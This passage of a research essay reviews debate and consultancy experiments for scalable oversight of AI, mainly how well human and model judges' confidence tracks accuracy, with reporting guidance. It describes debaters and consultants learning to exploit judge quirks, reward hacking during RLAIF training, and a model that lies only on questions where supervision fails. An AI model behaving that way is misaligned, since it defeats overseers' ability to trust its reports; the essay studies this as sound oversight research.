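A judge's tendency to agree with the advocate is harder to notice in open consultancy, where the advocate chooses its own answer. If the advocate is right three times in four, a judge who always agrees and always reports 75% confidence is 75% accurate and perfectly calibrated, but never catches a mistake. Reporting results separately for cases where the advocate is right and where it is wrong would reveal the problem.

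To correct both faults, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgments from Michael and colleagues and from Khan and colleagues. They then compared calibration curves on held-out judgments, separately for debate and consultancy. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated under both protocols, and its probabilities no longer bunched at the ends of the scale.

That check covered transcripts in which the advocates were people or GPT-4-Turbo, so a judge calibrated on them could still misjudge other advocates. When the judge read consultancies by the Llama model, it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time at the start of the main training and about half the time at the end. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar or weaker arguments made the judge sceptical at first.

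### Two consultants who never meet

Removing the judge's bias towards agreement made consultancy a stronger baseline for debate, and Arnesen and colleagues strengthened it further by letting the judge hear a case for each answer without a debate. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. The consultants were trained only to persuade a judge who hears only one consultant.

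| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases side by side, with a chance to reply | 77% |

These figures are averages over successive stages of training, measured on 433 questions. The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven points of that gain remain when the judge sees two consultants who never see each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate on debates with one speech per side, where neither side could reply, as on debates with two. So a second case helped this judge a great deal, while rebuttal helped little or not at all. The debaters may have rebutted each other badly, or the judge may not have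 used their rebuttals.

Averaging a judge's confidence across two consultancy sessions, one for each answer, can correct overconfidence. Suppose a judge gives 80% to whichever answer it has just heard defended. It then gives A 80% in one session and 20% in the other. The average is 50%, which is correct for a judge that has learned only that both answers have an advocate. If the judge instead gives A 40% after hearing the case for B, the average is 60%, which favors the answer with the stronger case.

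Averaging can also make a judge underconfident. Suppose a calibrated judge gives answer A a probability of 80% after the case for A and 60% after the case for B. If the two cases are independent evidence and the starting odds are even, the judge should multiply the odds, 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, to get 6 to 1, or 86%. The average is only 70%. A difference in calibration between ensembled consultancy and debate can therefore come from the averaging as well as from the way the arguments are presented.

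The judge was four percentage points more accurate after debate training. Consultancy training brought no such gain, and the consultants' growing success seems to have come partly from quirks of this particular judge. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The two judges' results agreed almost perfectly on which debaters won more often (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on which consultants did (0.51). A consultant that has learned what this judge finds convincing can raise the judge's confidence without giving better evidence, and the earlier calibration check would not detect that.

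Debate does not remove the risk that models learn to exploit a judge. Carro and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debaters trained against a weaker model judge learned to do this, although the training also improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning.

### Confidence that follows an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues gave the same questions and 0–100 confidence scale to eight language models. Five were commercial, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, and three were small open models. This part of the study covers more than 75,000 judgments.

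The commercial models began with accuracies between 84% and 93%, so to obtain judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into the models' standing instructions. They gave half of these judges a true belief about the topic and the other half the false opposite, and instructed them all to answer from that point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

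The averages for Claude Sonnet 4 as a single judge show that its confidence depended little on its accuracy. The last column treats the 0–100 rating as a percentage.

| Assigned belief and protocol | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after | Confidence after | Confidence minus accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, consultancy | 84.4% | 85.1 | 76.6% | 81.5 | +4.9 |
| None, debate | 85.3% | 86.0 | 78.9% | 84.7 | +5.7 |
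| True, consultancy | 92.0% | 86.6 | 75.0% | 80.1 | +5.1 |
| True, debate | 91.4% | 86.6 | 93.4% | 82.2 | −11.2 |
| False, consultancy | 11.0% | 82.8 | 21.0% | 77.3 | +56.3 |
| False, debate | 13.1% | 82.8 | 8.1% | 79.9 | +71.8 |

When the model judge had no assigned belief, its average confidence almost matched its accuracy before the arguments. Afterwards it was about five points overconfident under either protocol, because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did. When it had an assigned belief, its average confidence after a debate was about 80, whether it was right 93% of the time or 8%.

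Consultancy pulled both groups of judges towards 50% accuracy. Judges assigned a true belief abandoned right answers and those assigned a false belief abandoned wrong ones, as one would expect if the model tended to agree with the consultant. Debate pushed each group slightly further towards its assigned belief. Hearing both sides seems to have let the model find support for the view it started with.

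Carro and colleagues also ran seven protocols with panels of three or seven model judges. Each judge first read the debate alone, and average confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points in every protocol, while accuracy hardly changed. For instance, in panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges that later discussed the case, confidence fell from 84.5 to 80.0 and accuracy went from 51.1% to 50.5%. If confidence is read as a percentage, overconfidence shrank from about 33 points to about 29. The judges became better calibrated by that measure without becoming more accurate, as in the earlier example of an opponent who only makes judges cautious.

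A drop in confidence after a debate did not reliably indicate that a judge had changed its mind for the worse. When it started with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% accuracy, the largest correction among the commercial models, while its confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8. Small open models could be confidently wrong whether their accuracy rose or fell. When the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 4B to give it a persona likely to hold the true belief, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4% after the debate, while its confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3.

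These small models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments, like the judges in Khan and colleagues' study. Llama 3.1 8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

### When confidence points the wrong way

Carro and colleagues computed AUROC to measure whether a judge is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones, which averages cannot show. After the debate, AUROC in the panel protocols was 0.83 to 0.89 for judges with a true belief and 0.10 to 0.37 for judges with a false one.

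An AUROC below 0.5 means that the judge tends to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. At 0.10, a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one about nine times in ten. If a supervisor accepted only such a judge's most confident verdicts, raising the confidence threshold would tend to remove right answers first and lower accuracy.

Both results could arise if judges report more confidence in answers that fit their assigned beliefs, whether or not those answers are right. For example, a judge might always report 85 for answers that fit its belief and 75 for the others. If the belief were true, every right answer would get higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC would be 1. If it were false, AUROC would be 0. Pooling equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs, at the accuracies Claude Sonnet 4 had after debates, would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

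The real judges were not quite as extreme. In a regression that included both factors, agreement with the assigned belief added 10.0 points of confidence, almost three times the 3.5 points added by correctness. A judge with a true belief would therefore be 13.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while a judge with a false belief would be 6.5 points less confident in its right answers.

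Reversing the scale would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90. But a supervisor would first have to know that the judge's belief was false, and would then have little need for the judge.

Confidence was somewhat useful for comparing judges. In panels of seven, a simple majority vote after the debate was right 56.3% of the time, while a vote weighted by recalibrated confidence was right 62.1% of the time. The weighted vote did much better than the majority vote when four of the seven judges had a false belief (42.9% against 20.7%) and worse when four had a true one (81.3% against 91.9%). Judges with a true belief may have been slightly more confident on average, which would help them when they are outnumbered. The overall gain could be due to chance. The debate did not create it, because the weighted vote was already right 63.1% of the time before the judges read any arguments.

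These beliefs came from an instruction, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found it contradictory to argue from a point of view and also revise it. The stated confidence may therefore partly reflect the role the model was playing. A false belief acquired in training might have a weaker or stronger effect on a model's confidence. The experiment does show that a judge's background view can make its confidence higher on correct answers than on wrong ones where the view is true, and lower where the view is false.

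### Whether a model can stand in for a person

When Khan and colleagues gave people and GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts, the two erred in opposite directions, so replacing the people with the model would have reversed the finding about calibration in debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, which used the same confidence scale and debater model for both kinds of judge, people's average confidence rose by 16 points after a consultancy and by 10 after a debate, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's fell after both.

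A model judge may rank the protocols as people do even if its numbers are off, but it does not always do so. In Khan and colleagues' study, both the human judges and GPT-4-Turbo were more accurate with debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, people improved only after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no better after debates than after consultancies. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. GPT-4-Turbo could not see the story, so it was in much the same position as the human judges, but Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew the facts about the technologies already.

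The most direct comparison comes from discussions in which one person and two models considered the same debate. The person's confidence rose along with accuracy at each stage. The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, even for models with a false belief, which were right less than a third of the time.

A model's confidence cannot replace a person's by default, however researchers obtain it. The most promising way to make the substitution work is to fine-tune the model on human judgments, as Arnesen and colleagues did. Researchers then need to check the model against people's judgments of the same transcripts, and check it again when the advocates change. Arnesen and colleagues' judge had been calibrated on other advocates, and it sided with the Llama consultant only 36% of the time.

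## Whether better calibration under debate is evidence of progress

In a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argued that better calibration under debate is evidence of progress. Michael, whose group ran the human debates about stories hidden from the judge, wants debate to extend what a human judge can assess, and to keep the judge calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes on questions the judge could not settle alone. His judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, which he called "a step in the right direction".

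A supervisor could keep the verdicts the judge is confident in and send the rest for review. At the 75% threshold in Khan and colleagues' static debates, a supervisor with 1,000 questions would keep 650 answers, about 39 of them wrong, and have 350 questions left to review.

Supporters can also point out that the advantage appeared in several studies and with more than one kind of judge. It appeared with Michael's judges and with the human judges in the Khan and Rahman studies. GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4, however, was no better calibrated after debate than after consultancy.

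Researchers apply these experiments to future AI systems through an analogy they call sandwiching. A judge who can't see the story stands in for a non-expert, and someone who has read it stands in for an expert. If debate raises the non-expert to expert level, experts who use debate might be able to supervise systems that know more than they do. Michael cautions that his results come from one kind of task, that language models are still poor debaters and judges, and that making a supervisor more accurate does not yet make the model more truthful. Other researchers have objected to both the comparison with consultancy and the analogy.

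### An advocate who is wrong half the time

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called consultancy "a weak baseline to beat" because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions, and they compared it with several alternatives. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued about 128 questions from each of nine datasets, and four language models served as judges, from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In some datasets the advocates had an article that the judge could not see, while in the others everyone had the same information.

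Judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy and open debate by reusing the same transcripts, keeping only the sessions in which the advocate had been assigned the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. Gemini's direct answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

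Open consultants convinced the judge about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In open debate, judges sided with the model's chosen answer less often, so they were slightly less accurate when that answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on the questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and the weaker judges did worse with open debate.

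Debate can catch more mistakes and still have lower overall accuracy because there are few mistakes to catch. If the advocate is right 88% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in judges' accuracy when it is right cancels a gain of 7.3 points when it is wrong. The ratio is 5.3 to 1 if the advocate is right 84% of the time, 2.4 to 1 at 71%, and 1 to 1 at 50%. The size of debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the experimenters let the advocate be wrong, even if judges react to each argument in the same way.

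In open consultancy, a judge's calibration should depend on how often the consultant is right, but Kenton and colleagues did not collect probabilities. They prompted the judge to state only its answer, 1 or 2. They also described the consultant as someone who "argues for the correct or incorrect answer", without saying how often it is right. A judge can be calibrated only if it knows or guesses that rate, and one that assumed the consultant was equally likely to be right or wrong would tend to be underconfident.

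Assigned consultancy represents the worst case, a system that has learned to mislead, while open consultancy represents today's systems, which mostly argue for what is true. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticise both. They point out that debate will naturally beat assigned consultancy, because the consultancy judge hears only the wrong side half the time. Against open consultancy, they imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight.

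A claim that debate makes judges better calibrated would be much stronger if it held against both consultants who are assigned an answer and consultants who choose their own. The human studies that reported better calibration used the first kind.

### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an advocate does by telling the truth. They run each question twice, once with the advocate defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, and record the probability the judge gives to the defended answer each time. If these probabilities are p₁ for the true answer and p₀ for the false one, the agent score difference is

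ASD = log p₁ − log p₀.

A judge who believes a truthful advocate with probability p₁ = 0.8 and a lying one with probability p₀ = 0.6 gives an ASD of 0.29. The experimenter doesn't need to decide how often the advocate lies, because ASD compares the two cases directly. ASD also allows a comparison with a judge who hears no advocate, for whom p₀ is 1 − p₁ because the judge reports the same beliefs whichever answer is being scored. The same holds for debates in which identical debaters speak simultaneously.

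They tested this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To avoid infinite logarithms, they used a version based on the Brier score, which simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₀) and has a maximum of 2. They also scored the judge's own probabilities with a negative Brier score, where values closer to zero are better.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 1.235 | −0.238 |
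| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.545 to −0.629 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.142 to −0.158 |

About 85% of debate's advantage over consultancy came from consultants making the judge do worse than it did with no advocate. Debate only slightly raised the average probability the judge gave the true answer, from about 81% when it worked alone to between 84% and 86%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did far less harm. But the consultants' instructions also differed from those given to the other advocates, which could explain some of the drop. The experiment was small and used only one judge model.

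The agent score difference avoids the baseline problem, but it cannot replace a calibration measure because an overconfident judge can get a higher score than a calibrated one. Suppose a judge picks the right side in 80% of debates. If the judge always reports 80% confidence, it gives the true answer an average probability of 0.68 and the score is 0.72. If it reports 100% for the same verdicts, the score rises to 1.20.

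### What the opponent adds

Judges are also right more often in debates, and as the arithmetic of the Brier score showed, that can improve a calibration measure without any change in how judges assess themselves. Supporters can fairly reply that a supervisor benefits either way. But if the improvement comes from better verdicts, it shouldn't be counted as progress separate from the gain in accuracy.

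Most of the studies also lack the control conditions needed to isolate the opponent's effect. One such control is a judge who hears no arguments. Its absence matters little in the hidden-story experiments, because judges start near 50%. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's confidence before the arguments, which serves a similar purpose.

The control matters more when the judge can work on the question alone. On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-3.5 compared with answering unaided (p = 0.037). It made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with it. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so we can learn little from that result about a weak judge supervising a strong model. On questions with a hidden article, every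 judge was most accurate when given the article.

The other missing condition is two advocates who argue for opposite answers but never respond to each other. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, this condition produced most of debate's gain in accuracy. Other experiments also suggest that the exchange itself adds little. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no effect from changing the number of turns, though they warn that their mathematics problems may be too easy for this to be strong evidence, since in the original theory extra rounds help only on harder classes of problem.

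If two separate essays calibrate a judge as well as a debate does, the improvement in calibration is real but doesn't support the claim that debaters expose each other's lies. Arnesen and colleagues' result concerns accuracy, and confidence may not follow the same pattern.

### Still too sure at the top

A protocol can produce better calibration than consultancy and still be unsafe to rely on. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges were overconfident at the top of the scale after debates as well as consultancies. If judges report 95% confidence but are right 85% of the time, a supervisor who trusts that figure will expect 50 wrong labels in every 1,000 and get 150.

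Disputed answer keys may account for some of this overconfidence. A supervisor can correct the rest by grading a sample of verdicts, provided the correction holds for other questions, but there is reason to doubt that it will. Among the verdicts judges were most confident in, about 6% were wrong in Khan and colleagues' static debates and 25% in Carro and colleagues' science debates. The two studies used different confidence scales and kept different shares of verdicts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a confidence threshold set on the first study would let through more mistakes than expected in the second.

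### When there is no hidden text to quote

Judges of the hidden-story debates may have been calibrated largely because they could trust the verified quotations they were reading. Kenton and colleagues point to an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together. Kenton and colleagues doubt that a supervisor of superhuman systems would have a comparable tool for checking claims.

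In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this advantage. Their judges saw the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a stronger model's proposed answer. In open consultancy, the model defended its answer. In debate, a critic (another copy of the stronger model) decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for its view. The judge labeled the answer right or wrong.

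Elasky and colleagues scored the labels with macro-F1. The F1 score for each label combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label and the share of cases deserving the label that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "right" and "wrong", so a judge who always agrees with the proposer scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see whether it had checked the answer for itself.

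| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate in macro-F1, points | Judge checked the answer in consultancy | Judge checked the answer in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% | 31% |
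| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler judge prompt halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. In these three pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the proposed answer. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect. All five debaters solved the problems better than their judges did, so having a stronger debater was not enough for debate to help.

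Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Where debate failed, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, so we can't tell from these results which one matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable.

Debate can therefore improve verdicts without a hidden text, provided the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. This answers the objection for verdicts but not for calibration, which the main results don't cover, though they do suggest where problems might arise. Judges who had a better critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they had in effect adopted its opinion, and their confidence should then be about as high as the critic's accuracy. A judge who only notices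 that someone disagrees has no such guide and may become less confident in right and wrong answers alike.

Extra speeches made no measurable difference here either. Full debates and debates with only opening statements led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairs. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate on the code tasks. This is consistent with Arnesen and colleagues' result because their second consultant argued for the opposite answer, whereas this one added more advocacy but did not check the proposed solution.

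### Arguments too long to check

Advocates in most of these experiments were only prompted to be persuasive. If developers used debate to train models, the advocates would spend thousands of rounds learning what persuades the judge. A judge whose confidence is well calibrated on ordinary arguments might be poorly calibrated on the arguments that this training would produce.

One such kind is the long argument, seen in physics debates in 2020, that contains a mistake neither debater can locate. Beth Barnes described it that year, and researchers now call it the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the chances are independent, the whole argument is sound with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The honest debater can truthfully say that the argument probably contains a mistake, but if the judge asks where, any step the debater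 picks will probably be correct.

Judges who follow the usual rule of debate, that a claim nobody can refute is probably true, will believe the false claim. If they instead reject every long argument, they will also reject the sound ones, which look the same. The best they can do is report a confidence of something like 37%. Debates about short stories hardly test whether judges would do this, because judges can usually check a claim about the plot against a quotation.

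Theorists have proposed protocols meant to reduce the danger. Elasky and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, and argue that its theoretical analysis doesn't directly apply to their protocol. How often trained debaters would find such arguments on real tasks is an open question.

### Training models by debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, it also read a critique by the model that wrote the solution. The judge voted eight times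 on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the answer key only to monitor training.

In the baseline without debate, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. The difference in peak accuracy is modest, but the stability matters more in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

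Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. They did not report calibration, but the share of eight votes can be read as a rough measure of confidence. In the baseline, average votes for the solver rose as its answers got worse, so a supervisor who trusted the votes would have become increasingly overconfident. Debate limited the rise in reward, which is indirect evidence that an opponent can protect a judge's calibration during training. The evidence is indirect because the reward also includes penalties for format and length, and because a unanimous vote shows that the judge is consistent, not that it is right.

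According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the debaters that learned to exploit a weaker judge in Wells and colleagues (2026) started from a model that had already nearly mastered the study's easier mathematics dataset. They also describe work by Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by generating several speeches and selecting the best. In that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Neither description mentions a measure of judge confidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues needed word limits on critiques to keep their critic from exploiting the judge.

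Another experiment rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, even though a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a judge's confidence does not automatically move towards the truth when someone who knows the truth argues for it.

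### Filtering labels and rewarding debaters

Researchers often call a judge's confidence useful without saying what for. It can be used to choose which verdicts to keep or to reward the debaters, and a judge can be good enough for one use but not the other.

A filter works only if the judge is generally more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. Uniform overconfidence does little harm, because the supervisor can raise the threshold, but the supervisor has to know how accurate the verdicts above the threshold are for that kind of question. Review also requires a reviewer who can do better than the judge. There may be no such reviewer for questions that no person can check, and the doubtful cases then drop out of the training data. The remaining data is tilted towards easy questions, and its mistakes are the ones the judge was most confident about. Elasky and colleagues consider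 wrongly accepted answers more harmful than wrongly rejected ones, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas wrong rejections only withhold a reward.

When debaters are rewarded according to the judge's confidence, a truthful case has to get a higher reward than a false one on each question, and this has to remain so after the debaters have adapted to the judge. Good calibration does not ensure this. Suppose a judge gives 80% to one side in every debate, and that side is telling the truth on four questions out of five and lying on the fifth. The judge is perfectly calibrated, and a supervisor who keeps all the verdicts as labels correctly expects one in five to be wrong. But on the fifth question, lying gets a reward of 0.8 and honesty gets 0.2. More training won't average out this error, because the judge repeats it every time the debaters meet that question.

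Whether the model becomes more honest overall depends partly on whether it can recognise that kind of question. If it can't, honesty scores higher on average, at 0.68 against 0.32. If it can, it may learn to be honest on the first four and lie on the fifth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly suggest looking at a protocol's worst agent score differences as well as its average, because a powerful system might need only one lapse in supervision to do serious damage.

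The two uses overlap because developers would probably train models on the labels that pass the filter. The model would then learn whatever makes a judge confident, though less directly than a debater who receives the judge's confidence after every speech. In both cases, a calibration curve measured before training may no longer be accurate afterward.

### Results that would count for and against

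If judges are better calibrated after debate than after an assigned consultancy, that is weak evidence of progress, because several explanations other than debate working also predict it. Evidence that distinguishes between these explanations would be stronger.

| Test | Would count for progress | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against an advocate who chooses its answer and is usually right | Fewer mistakes after debate among an equal share of the surest verdicts | Judges who simply trust the advocate do as well |
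| Debate against two cases that never meet | Confidence separates right from wrong better when debaters can reply | No difference, or a difference only in accuracy |
| Adding an opponent when the first advocate is right, and when it is wrong | Confidence in the advocate's answer falls mainly when it is wrong | Confidence falls equally in both cases |
| Questions that neither debater can settle, such as obfuscated arguments | Judges report about 50% | Judges remain sure of one side |
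| Successive stages of debater training | The surest verdicts stay as accurate as judges say they are | Confidence holds steady or rises while accuracy falls |

The training test comes closest to how developers would use debate. Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have each run part of it, tracking the accuracy of the judge's verdicts as the debaters improved. Both found that judges did better with debate than with a single advocate. If the judge's confidence also stayed accurate on new questions, and did so for longer than with a single advocate given the same amount of training, that would be much better evidence of progress than any comparison between untrained advocates. If a debate-trained model made the judge steadily more confident without making it more often right, that would be evidence against progress, even if calibration looked good at the start.

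## How to report confidence and accuracy in these experiments

Papers on debate experiments often don't report how many judgments each point on a calibration curve represents, or whether judges were less confident when the consultant was wrong. Researchers could report both from data they already have. The steps below follow the order of an experiment, from the judges' instructions to the final table.

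### Before the first session

Experimenters should ask judges for the probability that their chosen answer is right, on a scale from 50% (a coin toss) to 100% (certain), and print the exact wording in the paper. With an unlabelled 0–100 rating, the same judgments can look calibrated or overconfident depending on what 0 means, and nobody can determine afterwards what judges took it to mean.

The paper should also state what judges gained by reporting their confidence honestly. For example, experimenters could pay one dollar minus the squared error for each judgment. A judge who is 70% confident in an answer can then expect 79 cents for reporting 70% and 73 cents for reporting 95%. Few judges would notice this difference on their own, so the instructions should tell them that honest reports pay best on average.

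Judges should state their confidence both before and after the arguments. The change shows how the arguments affected each judge, and the starting numbers show whether the groups began with similar confidence. However, judges may be reluctant to move away from a number they have already given. A separate group of judges who answer the same questions with the same time to think, but with no advocate, provides a second baseline without this problem.

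The no-advocate arm has to use the same questions as the other arms. Khan and colleagues collected 480 judgments from people who saw only the question and the two answers, not the story, and 60% of these judgments were correct. The wording of the questions may have hinted at the correct answers. But these judgments covered 24 questions, and the main test used a different set of 47, so the choice of questions could explain part of judges' higher accuracy after debates.

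Each judge should work under every protocol, with the order randomised. Rahman and colleagues ran all their consultancies first, with 68 judges, and then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised. They were about as accurate as the consultancy judges before the sessions (63.2% against 61.4%), which suggests that they knew no more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Michael and colleagues developed their consultancy baseline in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and their participant pool changed in the meantime.

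Finally, the researchers should choose one main score that fits their claim and write it down before they see any results. For a claim that judges reach the truth more often, the main score is accuracy. For a claim about calibration, it is reliability. For a claim that a supervisor can trust the surest verdicts, it might be accuracy among the half of verdicts with the highest confidence. The same document should say how many judgments they plan to collect and which sessions they will discard.

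### Which judgments to count

The main results should use only the judge's last confidence report from each session. Reports from earlier turns should go on a separate curve, because including them can reverse a comparison. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, AI debates had the lowest ECE when reports from every turn counted. On final reports alone, human debates had the lowest ECE, at 0.11, while AI debates had 0.16, almost the same as the 0.17 for consultancies, whether the consultant was a person or an AI model.

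Consultancies then need splitting by whether the consultant was right. Random assignment rarely gives an exact half, and judges do much better with a consultant who is right. The counts that Rahman and colleagues published make the split possible for their 448 consultancies:

| | Judge ended up agreeing | Judge ended up disagreeing | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right (218 sessions) | 183 | 35 | 83.9% |
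| Consultant was wrong (230 sessions) | 144 | 86 | 37.4% |

Averaging the two accuracies reweights these results to an even split and gives 60.7% instead of the raw 60.0%. The correction is larger for judges with mainstream beliefs, whose consultants happened to be wrong in 119 of 227 sessions. These judges' accuracy rises from 55.9% to 57.3%, and debate's advantage for them shrinks from 15.2 points to 13.8. The calibration curve and every other score should use the same weights, which count each session with a right consultant 224/218 times and each session with a wrong one 224/230 times.

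Separate calibration curves for judges who agreed with the consultant and judges who disagreed can reveal errors that a single curve misses. Judges who ended up agreeing were right in 183 of 327 sessions (56%), and those who disagreed were right in 86 of 121 (71%). If every judge had reported 60% confidence, a single curve for all sessions would show perfect calibration, even though judges would have been four points overconfident when they agreed and eleven points underconfident when they disagreed.

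### Drawing the curve

Reports should label every point on a calibration curve with the number of judgments behind it. A point at 60% accuracy could represent 3 right answers out of 5 or 300 out of 500, and the second is a much more precise estimate. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) includes a histogram on each calibration plot to show how often forecasters used each part of the probability scale. The histogram has ten equal bins, although the curve does not use them.

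The choice of bins can greatly change a calibration curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different curves. The human consultancies of Michael and colleagues produced only 96 final judgments, so their curve could be just as unstable.

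Equal-width confidence bins are easy to read, but some may be almost empty. Equal-count bins avoid that, but they can be very wide where judgments are sparse, and they fail when many judges give the same number. If 40 out of 100 judges report 95%, any split of those 40 into different bins is arbitrary. Plotting both lets a reader see whether the conclusion depends on the binning.

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a third curve that requires no choice of bins. Their method, CORP, fits the curve closest to the data, assuming only that accuracy does not fall as stated confidence rises. The fitting algorithm merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident one is less accurate. The table applies the method to 80 invented judgments.

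| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 55% |
| 65% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 73% |
| 85% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 73% |
| 95% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy drops from 60% to 50% between the two lowest groups, so the algorithm pools them into one group with 11 right out of 20. It also pools the 75% and 85% groups, into one with 22 right out of 30. Accuracy now rises at every step, so the algorithm stops, leaving three bins determined by the data. A long flat stretch in the fitted curve means that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones over that range.

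Accuracy can fall as confidence rises. Carro and colleagues gave model judges false beliefs, and those judges were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A fitted curve that cannot slope downwards would show this as a flat line, so the ordinary binned curve should appear next to it.

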